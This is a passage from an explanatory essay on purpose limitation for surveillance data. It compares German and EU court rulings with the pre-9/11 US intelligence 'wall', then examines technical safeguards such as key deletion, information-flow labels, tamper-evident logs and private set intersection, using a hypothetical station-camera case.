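Under the German test, the security service cannot give the drug squad the station footage. The squad is a different authority, so it would be using the footage for a new purpose, and a small drug sale is not a particularly serious crime. After the 2022 ruling, the service could not justify the transfer by arguing that filming a public concourse is much less intrusive than tapping a phone. Nor could it send a short tip instead of the film, because the Federal Constitutional Court also applied the rule to information derived from the data.

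Suppose the cameras show a man handing someone a pistol, an envelope of cash and a photograph of a woman who changes trains there every evening. Her life is in danger, and the film points to a specific person and a likely place. If a clear law permits the transfer, the service can tell the police, even though the police could never have screened a million passages a day themselves. If the killing has already happened, the service could also give prosecutors the film, since it would support a suspicion of murder with specific facts.

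The EU ruling does not strictly apply to the station, because it concerns records that governments order phone and internet companies to keep. Its reasoning would still bar the transfer for the drug sale, and seems to bar it for the murder too, because the service collected the footage in response to a threat to national security and the Court of Justice ranks even serious crime below such threats. But Dwyer's case concerned a past killing, and a judge who learned that a woman was likely to die tomorrow would probably try hard to find an exception.

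Both tests would stop police from using the data against the man selling drugs, but only the German one would let them use it to investigate the murder. The German judges ask whether the new purpose is serious enough to justify intrusive surveillance, while the European judges ask whether it is at least as important as the original one. The European rule is harder to stretch, since a prosecutor cannot get around it by describing a crime as especially grave, but it is also much harder to defend to the woman's family.

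### The two dissents of 2016

Two German judges thought that even the more flexible test went too far. One of them, Wilhelm Schluckebier, was mainly concerned with coincidental findings, such as evidence of one crime that turns up during surveillance for another. In his dissent from the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, he wrote that the majority would make the state "stand back and ignore" dangers to important interests and let crimes happen, and so fail in its duty to protect people. He accepted the test for bugged homes and remote searches, but not for other kinds of surveillance.

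His objection is strongest for moderately serious crimes. A swindler who picks out confused elderly passengers at the station and empties their bank accounts does great harm, but his crime is probably not "particularly serious" in the court's sense. Under the rule for intelligence data, a security service officer who sees him do it on film cannot tell the police. Supporters of the bar have to accept that some people will be harmed in this way.

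Michael Eichberger agreed with most of the majority's general standards, including the idea that a new purpose is a separate intrusion. But he thought the majority had forgotten that the authorities already held the data lawfully. He argued that the serious harm happens when officers listen to someone at home, and that later use only prolongs it. He therefore wanted to drop the special rule for homes and computers, the one part of the test that Schluckebier found defensible.

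The majority answered that its test was, if anything, more generous than the earlier case law, because it no longer required a fresh danger or suspicion for most transfers of police data. If the test also stopped requiring a comparably serious purpose, purpose limitation would hardly constrain police work outside the special cases of homes and computers.

The dissenters' case for an exception is also weaker for anything like the station cameras, because both had targeted surveillance in mind. Eichberger stressed that the powers mostly did not allow indiscriminate collection, and Schluckebier noted that the police had used them in only a few cases in more than seven years. Officers who follow one suspect will occasionally make a coincidental finding, but if they film everyone in a station for a month, nearly everything they record is coincidental, so an exception for coincidental findings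 would leave very little of the rule.

### Do detailed safeguards make intrusive powers respectable?

Some critics attack the German approach from the opposite side, arguing that judges who explain in detail how to share data constitutionally give governments a set of instructions. On this view, the legislature then copies the required thresholds into its next law, and a power that once looked alarming has the court's approval.

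The history gives them some support. The 2013 judgment gave parliament until the end of 2014 to repair the counter-terrorism database law. An amending act followed that December and, according to the Federal Constitutional Court, also introduced the power to mine the data. In 2016 the court found fault with many details of the federal police law but accepted bugging and remote searches in principle. Schluckebier shared part of the complaint, as he thought extra provisions would make an overlong statute even harder to read without giving the people affected much more protection.

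Defenders can reply that parliament had passed each of these laws before anyone could challenge it. A court that refused to describe an acceptable version would have had to strike the power down completely or leave it alone, and few courts would strike down every power to bug a terrorist's flat. Clear thresholds also give a complainant a standard to test a law against, and several of these laws failed it. It is hard to know whether parliament would have been more cautious without the court's guidance. The sequence of events fits the critics' account, but it would look much the same if governments simply ask for more powers every few years.

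Delay is easier to show, because when the court finds a sharing rule unconstitutional, it often leaves the rule in force until parliament replaces it. The court allowed more than two years in its 2016 judgment and about fifteen months in its 2022 judgment. In comments for a parliamentary hearing, Arzt (2025) recounts that the court ruled against the federal police law again in October 2024 and later moved the deadline for changing it from July 2025 to March 2026. The court usually attaches conditions for the meantime, so a defective law does not always leave people unprotected. In 2022, for example, it immediately restricted Bavaria's transfers for prosecution to particularly serious crimes.

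### Germany's intelligence reform of 2026

The same constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, set another deadline in *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig* (2024), which found that a provision allowing the scanning of international communications for cyber threats was partly unconstitutional. The court said that people now depend so heavily on electronic communication that the intrusion was no longer comparable with the one it had assessed in 1999. It allowed the provision to continue until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

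Hausding (2026) reports in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* that the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a comprehensive reform of intelligence law on 13 November 2026 after a heated debate. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the reform gives the intelligence services powers to enter homes secretly, block data streams and shut down servers.

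These powers threaten the reasoning behind the transfer rule, which depends on intelligence services being unable to act on what they collect. Writing about the July draft for the civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, Görlitz (2026) argued in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* that a service with operational powers loses its claim to collect data on easier terms than the police. A bar on transfers also protects people less if the service can take some action against them without the police, using data it gathered under the looser rules.

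Görlitz also thought that some of the draft's transfer rules fell short of the court's standards. The judges derive those standards from the constitution, so parliament cannot lower them by ordinary law, but someone may have to bring a case to enforce them. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2024) had already published a constitutional complaint against the previous federal law on domestic intelligence, including its rules on passing data to prosecutors.

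One clause in the July draft closely resembles the station case. It would have let the domestic intelligence service require operators of public and private security cameras to stream live footage and hand over recordings. Görlitz called this disproportionate because it could reach practically everyone in Germany. The service could have used this power without a declared emergency if it considered a threat significant enough to watch.

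## The case for sharing the data and supervising its use

A bar on transfers can require a security officer who sees a crime in surveillance footage to tell nobody. Supporters of sharing argue, as the two German dissenters did, that the state already holds the footage lawfully and that ignoring it lets people come to harm.

Supporters of sharing also argue on practical grounds that an intelligence analyst often cannot tell which detail matters, because the person who would recognise it works elsewhere. A face that means nothing to the security service may belong to someone a police detective is looking for. Requiring a justification before each transfer assumes that somebody already knows what the information is worth. Supporters would rather let agencies share fairly freely and supervise how the data is used afterwards.

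Their main example is the barrier between American intelligence and criminal investigators before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Where the American barrier came from

The FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service. From 1956 to 1971, it ran a covert programme against domestic organisations and, eventually, dissidents. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, recounts that the bureau also tapped phones unlawfully and spied on political figures such as Martin Luther King. Congress investigated in the 1970s, and in 1978 it passed FISA, which required the FBI to get orders from a special court before watching foreign agents inside the country.

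Those orders were available on different terms from criminal warrants, so judges worried that prosecutors would use them as a shortcut. In *Truong* (1980), which concerned surveillance from before the Act, a federal appeals court held that the government could skip the usual warrant only while it was acting "primarily" for foreign intelligence reasons. The court upheld the exclusion of everything agents had collected after the case became mainly criminal. Other courts applied similar tests to FISA orders. The Justice Department concluded that agents could brief prosecutors on the results of FISA surveillance, but that prosecutors could not direct or control it. The barrier therefore began as a form of purpose limitation.

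Agents and prosecutors managed this informally until the FBI caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for Moscow, in 1994. They had consulted each other many times during the investigation. Richard Scruggs, who ran the office that took FISA applications to the court, the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, feared that a judge would find that the FBI had misused its warrants. Ames pleaded guilty, but Scruggs began requiring agents to get his office's approval before telling prosecutors anything from FISA surveillance. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures, which did not require the office's approval.

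### What the rules said and what officials believed

Grewe (2004), in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study for the Commission's staff, compared Reno's procedures with the way officials applied them. The differences were large:

| Question | The 1995 procedures | What officials believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Could FBI agents tell prosecutors about a crime? | They had to, if the facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. | Agents asked the review office first, and it usually advised against it. |
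| Could intelligence agents talk to criminal agents inside the FBI? | The procedures set no limit. | Many agents thought they could share no FISA information, and later no intelligence at all. |
| Did the rules cover CIA and National Security Agency material? | No. | Such material often failed to reach criminal investigators. |
| Could the FBI run intelligence and criminal cases on one person? | Nothing prohibited it. | Headquarters feared that a criminal case would cost it a FISA warrant. |

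The procedures let prosecutors give advice to help preserve the option of a prosecution, but not to steer the surveillance towards one.

The review office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it could not control what prosecutors learned. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". These threats made it safer to say nothing. In 1997 a working group considered asking Reno to restate the rules, but saw little point in a memo that only repeated them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that officials were not sharing information as the procedures intended.

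Some of the barriers were real. In December 1999, amid fears of attacks at the millennium, the FISA court restricted information from certain surveillance related to Osama bin Laden. Prosecutors and agents on the related criminal cases could see it only with the court's permission. The court lifted this restriction in March 2000, then imposed a similar one later that year after learning of numerous errors in FBI applications. From November, everyone who saw the court's FISA material had to acknowledge the limits by signing a form that one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter".

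The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, restricted sharing more than Reno had required. She had ordered that reports from a few wiretaps carry a notice telling recipients not to share the reports with criminal investigators without the review office's permission. The NSA put the notice on every report about bin Laden because working out which ones needed it was too much trouble.

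### The summer of 2001

Khalid al Mihdhar, a future September 11 hijacker, attended a meeting of suspected extremists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. The CIA had surveillance photographs and knew that he held an American visa, but did not put him on the State Department's watchlist.

On 11 June 2001, an FBI analyst showed three of the photographs to agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. The agents asked why anyone had been following these men. She had found NSA reports that would have helped answer that question, but the reports carried the notice, so she said "the wall" prevented her from telling them more. She could have asked permission to share them but did not. A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about the visa and that Mihdhar had planned to visit New York. His information carried no such notice, but nobody asked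 him for it and he did not volunteer it. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and landed in New York on 4 July.

The FBI analyst learned of his arrival in late August and asked the New York office to look for him. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to help. She told him that the wall excluded him from the search and that he should destroy his copy of her request, although the NSA had already agreed to let criminal agents have its information. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The job went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and the request was marked "Routine", which gave the agent 30 days. On 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

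The 9/11 Commission thought that with more people, a different approach and some luck, the FBI might have found Mihdhar and another hijacker, Nawaf al Hazmi. Both men were using their real names. Detaining them could have derailed the plot.

The case of Zacarias Moussaoui went wrong in a similar way. Immigration officers arrested him that August after he aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school, and local FBI agents wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters told them not to open a criminal case because doing so might make the FISA court less willing to grant an intelligence warrant. Headquarters then decided it lacked the evidence for an intelligence warrant anyway. After that, the agents were free to ask prosecutors about a criminal warrant, but they told investigators they did not think of it.

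Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Commission that the 1995 rules had caused specific failures in the summer of 2001. Grewe concluded that the rules had not caused them. The rules did not cover CIA or NSA information or sharing between FBI agents, so they did not apply to the search for Mihdhar.

Supporters of sharing can reply that if trained people misread a rule for six years, despite repeated attempts to correct them, the misreading is one of the drawbacks of having the rule. This is a good reply, and a problem for anyone who wants officers to apply the German test before each transfer. But Mihdhar was a suspected terrorist sought by criminal investigators in a terrorism case, and the German test would probably have let them have the information, so his case is very little help in deciding whether the drug squad should be told about a small sale.

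### How Congress and the courts removed the barrier

Before the September 11 attacks, a senior official had to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of FISA surveillance. In October 2001 the Patriot Act changed the wording to "a significant purpose". It also let intelligence officers consult law enforcement officers about foreign threats.

In November 2001, the FISA court made the core of the 1995 procedures binding in all its cases. In May 2002, it rejected parts of Ashcroft's replacement, which allowed a complete exchange of information and advice. It also required agents and prosecutors to invite the review office to their meetings, a rule the government called a "chaperone requirement".

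The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had never heard a case before, and won. The judges held in *In re Sealed Case* (2002) that neither FISA nor the Constitution required these restrictions. They saw little sense in separating intelligence from prosecution in cases involving spies and terrorists, since FISA largely defines an American "agent of a foreign power" by reference to crimes, and arresting a spy is one way to stop him. They also objected that a test based on which officials take the lead creates confusion and penalises cooperation. The government was the only party, although civil-liberties groups and defence lawyers filed briefs against it, and the judges conceded that the constitutional question had no definitive answer.

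They did keep one limit. The government may not use FISA to investigate "wholly unrelated ordinary crimes". If terrorists rob a bank to pay for a bomb, agents can treat the robbery as part of the terrorism, but agents cannot use FISA to tap a suspected spy's phone just to catch him evading tax.

But FISA allows agents who find evidence of an ordinary crime by accident to keep it and pass it to the police. The limit restricts the government's reasons for starting to collect but does little about what it happens to pick up. Even those reasons are hard to check, because the review court told judges to rely on senior officials' stated reasons and not to investigate how a case began.

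### The NSU murders and Hesse's police software

Germany has its own version of this argument. The National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group, murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, while police spent years looking for the killers among the victims' relatives and associates.

The state of Hesse cited these murders in 2018 when it wrote a law for police software that searches several databases together. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the bill's drafters argued that police were missing warning signs because their systems worked separately, each with its own purposes and authorised users. They said the NSU case made this problem particularly evident.

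The software, which Hesse bought from the American company Palantir, combined police records, case files, phone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. It used no data from the domestic intelligence services, so it did not address any barrier between them and the police. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access to it. Police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of which were searches meant to prevent future crimes.

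A rare series of murders thus helped to justify a tool that police use every day. Everyday searches of the data may well be worthwhile, but the NSU case cannot show that they are. Linked databases also might not have helped the officers in that case, who were wrong about who the killers were.

### Stuntz's trade

In *Local Policing After the Terror*, the Harvard law professor William Stuntz (2002) accepted that police powers would grow after the September 11 attacks. He proposed letting police collect more information in exchange for limits on what they could do with it.

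He began with the difficulty of controlling a search that its target never notices. Officers will be tempted to ignore a ban because most violations stay secret, so he thought bans worked only if they were very clear. Requiring a warrant tends to fail too. If warrants are easy to get, judges approve nearly everything. In one study he cited, they refused only 7 of 84 applications, and they may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching. Police rarely use warrants that are hard to get. American courts issued 1,329 wiretap orders in 1998, in a country that made about 15 million arrests a year.

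Stuntz preferred to allow secret searches and restrict what police could do with the results. Under his proposal, police could disclose what they found only in a criminal trial, and only to prove serious crimes, which he suggested could mean violent felonies. He compared this to the rules for tax officials, who learn a great deal about people's finances but may not pass that information to a newspaper or to any official who asks.

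Limiting which crimes the data can be used for matters because American criminal law is so broad that police who search without suspicion can usually find something to charge. A government can use minor charges as a pretext for punishing its critics or keeping ordinary people afraid much more easily than it can use a murder charge.

Like the limit on Section 702 evidence, however, his proposal would let police use the results as leads unless it also covered derivative evidence.

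### Who decides what counts as serious?

Stuntz wanted the Supreme Court to impose his limits, and argued that its sweeping changes to criminal procedure in the 1960s showed it could. Legislatures can also set such limits, as Singapore's did for contact-tracing data and Congress did for Section 702.

The American barrier provides a small example of a threshold falling. In 1995 the FBI had to tell prosecutors about a "significant federal crime", and in August 2001 the Deputy Attorney General clarified that this meant "any federal felony". Stuntz noticed something similar in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed to fight terrorism. Some of its powers, including secret searches of property and access to records of whom people emailed, covered federal crime in general. He expected the states to copy them.

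A court can also shorten the list. In 2023, more than four years after Hesse passed its law, the Bundesverfassungsgericht found the law's threshold for precautionary searches too low. Until the state changed the law, police could run these searches only if they suspected a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state.

These examples are too few to show how often such lists grow, but the political pressure is mostly to lengthen them. Each shocking case gives a minister a reason to add a crime, and few politicians would campaign to remove one. A legislature could also broaden the definition of a serious crime, for instance by classing damage at a protest as terrorism. Police could then use the data against dissidents, which Stuntz had wanted to prevent.

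### Poor analysis and unreliable records

Critics of sharing think the wall gets too much of the blame for the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI could barely use the information it already had. Analysts often depended on personal contacts to see files, and a shortage of translators had left a backlog of intercepts. New agents spent three days of a 16-week course on counterterrorism and counterintelligence. In 2000, twice as many agents worked on drugs as on counterterrorism, and the Bureau judged performance largely by arrests and convictions. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart calls this "adaptation failure". The FBI might have done little with more information.

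The *Cole* agent is a difficult example for these critics. He saw why the lead mattered and offered to follow it up, but a mistake about the rules kept him out. His experience is a good argument for giving a specific lead to someone already working on a related case, but a much weaker one for linking entire databases.

Supervision has a weakness too, because supervisors mostly see what the agency writes down. The FISA court relied on the FBI to report whether a target also faced a criminal investigation and what agents had told prosecutors, and the FBI got this wrong in numerous applications. The court learned of many errors only because the review office reported them, and in March 2001 it banned an FBI supervisor who had helped prepare some of the applications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review later suggested that confusion over the 1995 procedures might have caused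 some of the mistakes, but even honest mistakes leave supervisors with false records. Section 702 has since added more elaborate checks, with mixed results.

### Sharing the station footage

Supporters of sharing would disagree among themselves about the man on the concourse. Under the review court's reasoning, the security service could tell the police about the drug sale because it had set up the cameras to find bombers and came across the sale by accident. But a detective who searched the stored footage for drug dealers would be using the emergency system to investigate an unrelated crime. He could be caught if the system logged his search and somebody checked the log. Stuntz would keep the footage out of a drug trial but allow it in a murder trial.

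Supervision could do more than exclusion to help the commuter whom the software keeps mistaking for a suspect. An auditor could find the false matches and have every agency delete them, even if the commuter was never charged. But if each of the month's 3,000 false matches took ten minutes to check, one auditor would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

The swindler who empties elderly passengers' bank accounts is a harder case for Stuntz because he uses no violence. A list limited to violent felonies would protect him, just as it protects the man selling drugs. Most people would probably want to add fraud to the list, but fraud can also include travelling on someone else's discount card, and the cameras also film passengers who do that.

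## The case for systems that cannot be turned to another use

Rules that exclude evidence, bar transfers or require supervision of searches still leave a month of station footage on a server. They depend on officials obeying them, including officials who disagree with them. Many engineers would rather build a system that never stores the footage, or stores it in a form the drug squad cannot open.

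Cryptographers often cite the case of the High Country Bandits, who robbed banks in the United States. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) recounts that the FBI collected records of every phone near three of the banks at the times of the robberies. About 150,000 phones appeared in the records, but only one had been near all three banks, and it belonged to one of the robbers. The search also gave the FBI the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people, and no procedure made it account for them. The public could not tell whether the FBI had deleted the numbers, investigated anyone else or given the list to another agency.

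HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* argues that if the FBI promised to delete the data on other phones, Americans would have to trust every agent to keep that promise. It proposes instead a method that finds the one phone the FBI is looking for without showing it any of the others.

Technical controls differ in whom they restrain. An outsider may break into the server, an employee may look up a former partner, the agency itself may officially approve a new use for the footage, or the government may change the law and order engineers to rebuild the system. Encrypting the server's disks stops a thief who steals them, but it doesn't stop a detective with a password. The man filmed selling drugs on the concourse has much more to fear from the detective.

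### Keeping the data on people's phones

The best-known system of this kind is exposure notification, which Apple and Google released in 2020 to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Each phone made a random key every day and used it to generate short codes. It broadcast these over Bluetooth, switching to a new one every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for about two weeks.

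If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded its recent daily keys to a health authority's server. Everyone else's phone downloaded the keys, worked out which codes those keys would have produced, and looked for those codes in its own list. A match triggered a warning on that phone only.

The server therefore held keys that infected people had volunteered, but no names, locations or record of who had met whom. Even with full access to it, police could not have worked out who attended a gathering. Some governments chose central databases instead, and police in a few countries later obtained data from them.

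The design limited governments as well as police. Apple and Google allowed only apps from public health authorities and did not let those apps collect location data. Britain first built a centralised app, but abandoned it in June 2020, partly because Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background. People who distrust governments may find this reassuring, but two companies also overruled an elected government's choice of public health system.

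The companies still controlled the phones. In 2021 researchers at the privacy firm AppCensus found that Android was also writing exposure data to a system log, which some preinstalled apps could read. That June, many Android users in Massachusetts discovered that Google had installed the state's app without asking them. Google said the notifications stayed off until a user turned them on, but the episode showed how easily a company can change software on millions of phones.

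Google has since moved another kind of data onto phones. American police often asked it for a list of every device near a crime scene, which it could produce because it stored many users' location histories. In December 2023 the company announced that it would keep these histories on users' phones instead. Once Google no longer holds the histories, a court cannot order it to search them.

Passengers can't take the station's footage home, so the nearest equivalent would be to run the face-recognition software inside each camera and send out only the matches.

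### Deleting the data and destroying the keys

Automatic deletion limits how much footage can be misused. At a million passages a day, the station holds footage of 30 million passages if it keeps recordings for 30 days, one million if it keeps them for a day, and about 42,000 on average if it keeps them for an hour.

Deleting a file may leave backups and copies on other servers. Engineers can address this by encrypting each day's footage with a different key. If footage is kept for 30 days, the system destroys the key for day 1 on day 31, which makes every encrypted copy from that day unreadable, including forgotten backups. Phones already use this method to erase their data in seconds. It works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key and the encryption remains secure.

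Deleting the keys doesn't protect footage that someone has already decrypted and exported, or a match that an officer has sent by text message. A government can also stop the deletion. If it extends the retention period from 30 days to a year, it keeps whatever the system still holds and everything the cameras record from then on. But it can't recover footage whose keys have already been deleted, so the deletion binds a later government more firmly than most legal promises do.

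Fast deletion can also harm innocent people. If police stop a commuter because of a false match, her lawyer may want the original footage to show how little she resembles the suspect, but the system may have already destroyed it.

### Checking what the data is for

In addition to the usual check on who is requesting a file, purpose-based access control checks why they want it. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li proposed tagging data with allowed and prohibited purposes, arranged in a tree from general to specific.

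At the station, "investigation" might be the general purpose, with "terrorism" and "ordinary crime" beneath it. "Station bombing" would come under terrorism, and "drug dealing" under ordinary crime. In Byun and Li's scheme, a prohibition overrides a permission and also rules out every purpose above and below the prohibited one in the tree. If the footage carried a tag that allowed investigation but prohibited ordinary crime, the system would refuse requests for "drug dealing" and for plain "investigation", since that could include drug dealing. It would accept only "terrorism" or "station bombing".

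It is hard to determine a user's real purpose. Byun and Li considered having the system infer it from context, but thought this might be hard to do accurately and efficiently. They had users state their purpose instead, and acknowledged that this alone would require complete trust in the users. Their system therefore checks whether a user's role permits the stated purpose, and it can add conditions such as working hours.

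This would stop a drug squad detective who has no role in the bombing inquiry, but not a member of the bombing team who selects "station bombing" as a favour to the detective. Byun and Li also left out what happens to the data after someone has read it.

Researchers are adapting the idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as databases and email. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a short-lived certificate for each request, which narrows what the agent may do. If an officer asks an agent to summarise a file, the agent might then be unable to email it, even if it is normally allowed to send email. The certificate covers only that action and does not prove that people will use the returned data properly.

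Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. They also point out that a stored result can remain available after an agent has lost access to the source. For example, if the security service withdrew an agent's access to surveillance footage, the agent might still have last week's summary of it in memory.

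### Labels that follow the data

*Data Flow Control* (2026) makes a similar criticism of databases, where existing controls govern permissions and stored data but not data in use. Information-flow control is meant to fill this gap by labeling data and carrying the label over to anything a program derives from that data.

*Flowsh* (2026) gives an example in which A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read something that a program derives from both. Likewise, only people with permission to see both station footage and phone records would be able to see a link chart based on them.

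*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes a system in which each owner of data decides who may read it. Suppose a railway company lets the security service and the police read its footage, while the security service lets only itself and a judge read its watchlist. A match uses both, so only the security service, which is on both lists, may read it. If the service later adds the police to its own list, they can read the match too, because the company already allows them. If the company had not allowed the police, the service could not have given permission on the company's behalf.

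Labels suit AI outputs well because they are meant to cover derived data, such as a match or a summary. But Myers and Liskov assumed that the programs would run on a platform everyone could trust. In a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, they conceded that information-flow control "has been difficult to put into practice".

Meta (2025) has since put a version into practice on a very large scale. Its Policy Zones system checks tens of millions of data flows a day, and requires derived data to carry restrictions at least as strict as those on its source. The rule extends to AI training. If engineers train a spam filter on restricted information about messages, such as delivery times, the trained model carries the same label. (Removing the data from a model afterwards is a separate problem.)

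Meta had to redesign the system. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes three early approaches that looked sound but left gaps, including a single policy for every purpose limit and a single checkpoint for every data store. Engineers can still override labels that the system has inferred for AI training, and they can reclassify data so that a restriction no longer spreads. They need this flexibility, but it means the labels restrict Meta only as far as Meta chooses. Meta reports how much data it checks, but not how often the checks have prevented misuse.

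Reclassification is a response to label creep, in which restrictions tend to spread until they block useful work. For example, an analyst adds one restricted clip to a report, the report goes into a case file, and soon nobody outside the bombing team can open the file.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in groups of AI agents without running any language models. The simulated tasks usually had 20 steps, some of which introduced restricted data. Any agent that received such data kept the restricted label from then on. The researchers counted how many steps introduced restricted data or took place under that label.

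With five agents and four restricted steps, sending everything through a central coordinator put about 5 percentage points more of the steps under restriction than letting the agents communicate directly. Adding agents also helped, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with roughly the square of the number of agents. No layout prevented label creep entirely, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that such systems also need a way to remove labels. Someone must then decide when to remove a label, and a detective who wants the footage has an interest in that decision.

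Language models make accurate labelling even harder. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through such a model an open challenge. If a model reads ten files and writes one paragraph, it is hard to tell which files influenced which sentence. The cautious choice is to apply all ten labels to the whole paragraph, which can leave nearly everything restricted.

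### Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite

A log can help someone discover a search, but it doesn't prevent one. American surveillance orders show why the records need protection. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues) recounts how the phone company Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker in September 2023 after receiving a fake search warrant.

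Ukani and colleagues explain that American warrants are still ordinary documents with no built-in way to detect forgery. Court staff print, stamp and scan them after a judge signs, which would break a normal digital signature. Their prototype checks for meaningful changes instead, and it identified every attempted forgery in their tests.

Frankle and colleagues designed a public ledger that people can add to but not edit. When a judge approves surveillance, the court posts a commitment, which keeps the order secret but prevents the judge from replacing it later. The police post a commitment to the request they send the company, with a mathematical proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The public can check that the steps agree without learning who the target is.

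*Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a 2014 draft paper from Princeton CITP by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh, describes protocols that let investigators read a phone company's record only if a court has issued a valid order for it and published a sealed version of that order. The phone company does not need to learn which record they read. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it.

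Both designs began as research code. Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose ideas inspired the ledger, called it a "proof of concept" in a statement from MIT CSAIL (2018), the computer science laboratory where researchers developed it. But web browsers routinely rely on tamper-evident logs to help expose fraudulent security certificates.

In the station case, suppose officer 417 belongs to the bombing team and has a friend in the drug squad. The friend sends him a photograph of the man on the concourse, and he searches the footage for it. The system writes this entry:

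| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,208 | Whether any numbers are missing |
| Time | 20 March, 22:14 | Whether the officer was on duty |
| Officer | 417 | Whether he belonged to the bombing team |
| Search | Photograph of a face, footage from 1–19 March | Whether that person was on the watchlist |
| Stated purpose | Station bombing | Whether the order allowed that purpose |
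| Result | Two clips viewed, none exported | Whether the video server's records agree |
| Code from entry 5,207 | 7c1e… | Whether anyone has altered an earlier entry |

The final field of each entry holds a code calculated from the whole of the previous entry, which makes tampering visible. If 417 later changes "two clips" to "none" in entry 5,208, that entry's code will no longer match the one in 5,209. He could recalculate every later code, but an auditor who had saved one of the old codes would notice.

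A careful auditor has a good chance of catching 417 here, because the man in the photograph is not on the watchlist. But suppose 417 is watching a clip for the bombing inquiry and notices the drug sale in the background. He phones his friend about it that evening. Every field in the log is correct, so the auditor finds nothing wrong.

The auditor may also miss a search that was never logged. A technician with direct access to the disks could copy the footage without using the search software. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches events. They reduce the problem by having the police and the company record the same transaction separately, so that either can expose the other. If the two conspire, they can post nothing or post matching false entries. This arrangement would not work at the station if the security service held the only copy of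 the footage and also ran the log.

### Locks that need several keys

Logs help people discover misuse afterwards. Splitting a decryption key between several holders can prevent it, because no holder can open the data alone.

The principle works even with a single digit. Suppose the key is 7, and three holders receive the numbers 2, 9 and 6. These add up to 17, and the last digit of the sum is the key. Someone who knows only the 2 and the 9 has a total of 11, and the third number could make the last digit of the sum anything from 0 to 9. So two holders together know no more about the key than someone who has none of the numbers.

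At the station, the holders might be the security service, a judge and the data-protection authority. This would restrain the service itself, which most of the other controls do poorly, but it depends on the holders being independent. If all three reported to the interior minister, one instruction would be enough to open everything.

Requiring every key holder to take part in decryption can also make the data impossible to recover. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its own election because one of its three trustees had lost a key. A system that needs any two of three keys still works if one is lost, but it also lets two holders decrypt the data without the third.

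The managers of the internet's central address directory already split control of its master key this way. The published systems for surveillance data are mostly prototypes.

A properly approved search may still be unjust. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, commented under the Princeton CITP post that once a state treats a whistleblower as a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant. The court and the investigators can then identify a journalist's source while following every step of the protocol.

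### Finding the one phone on three lists

Private set intersection lets several parties find the records that appear on all their lists without reading the other records. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a version for cases like the bank robberies.

Suppose 10,000 phones were near each of three crime scenes. The suspect's phone was near all three, and every other phone was near only one. Lists of the phones near each scene would contain 30,000 entries, three of them for the suspect's phone. In an ordinary search, police would see the phone numbers of 29,997 other people.

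In the private version, the lists are encrypted with the keys of three agencies. The storage encryption is randomised, so two copies of the same phone number look different and nobody can compare the lists. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code. After all three have done this, one code appears on all three lists. The agencies decrypt that code and leave the other 29,997 phone numbers encrypted.

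The temporary layers work because their order doesn't affect the result. Real systems use enormous numbers, but 23 is enough to show the idea. Agencies A, B and C choose the secret powers 3, 5 and 7. Each raises the number it receives to its own power, divides by 23 and passes on the remainder. For a phone whose number is 2:

A: 2³ = 8, remainder 8

B: 8⁵ = 32,768, remainder 16

C: 16⁷ = 268,435,456, remainder 18

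If the agencies go in the order C, A, B, the remainders are 13, 12 and again 18. A phone whose number is 3 ends up as 16. The agencies can therefore see that two codes match without knowing which phone they belong to.

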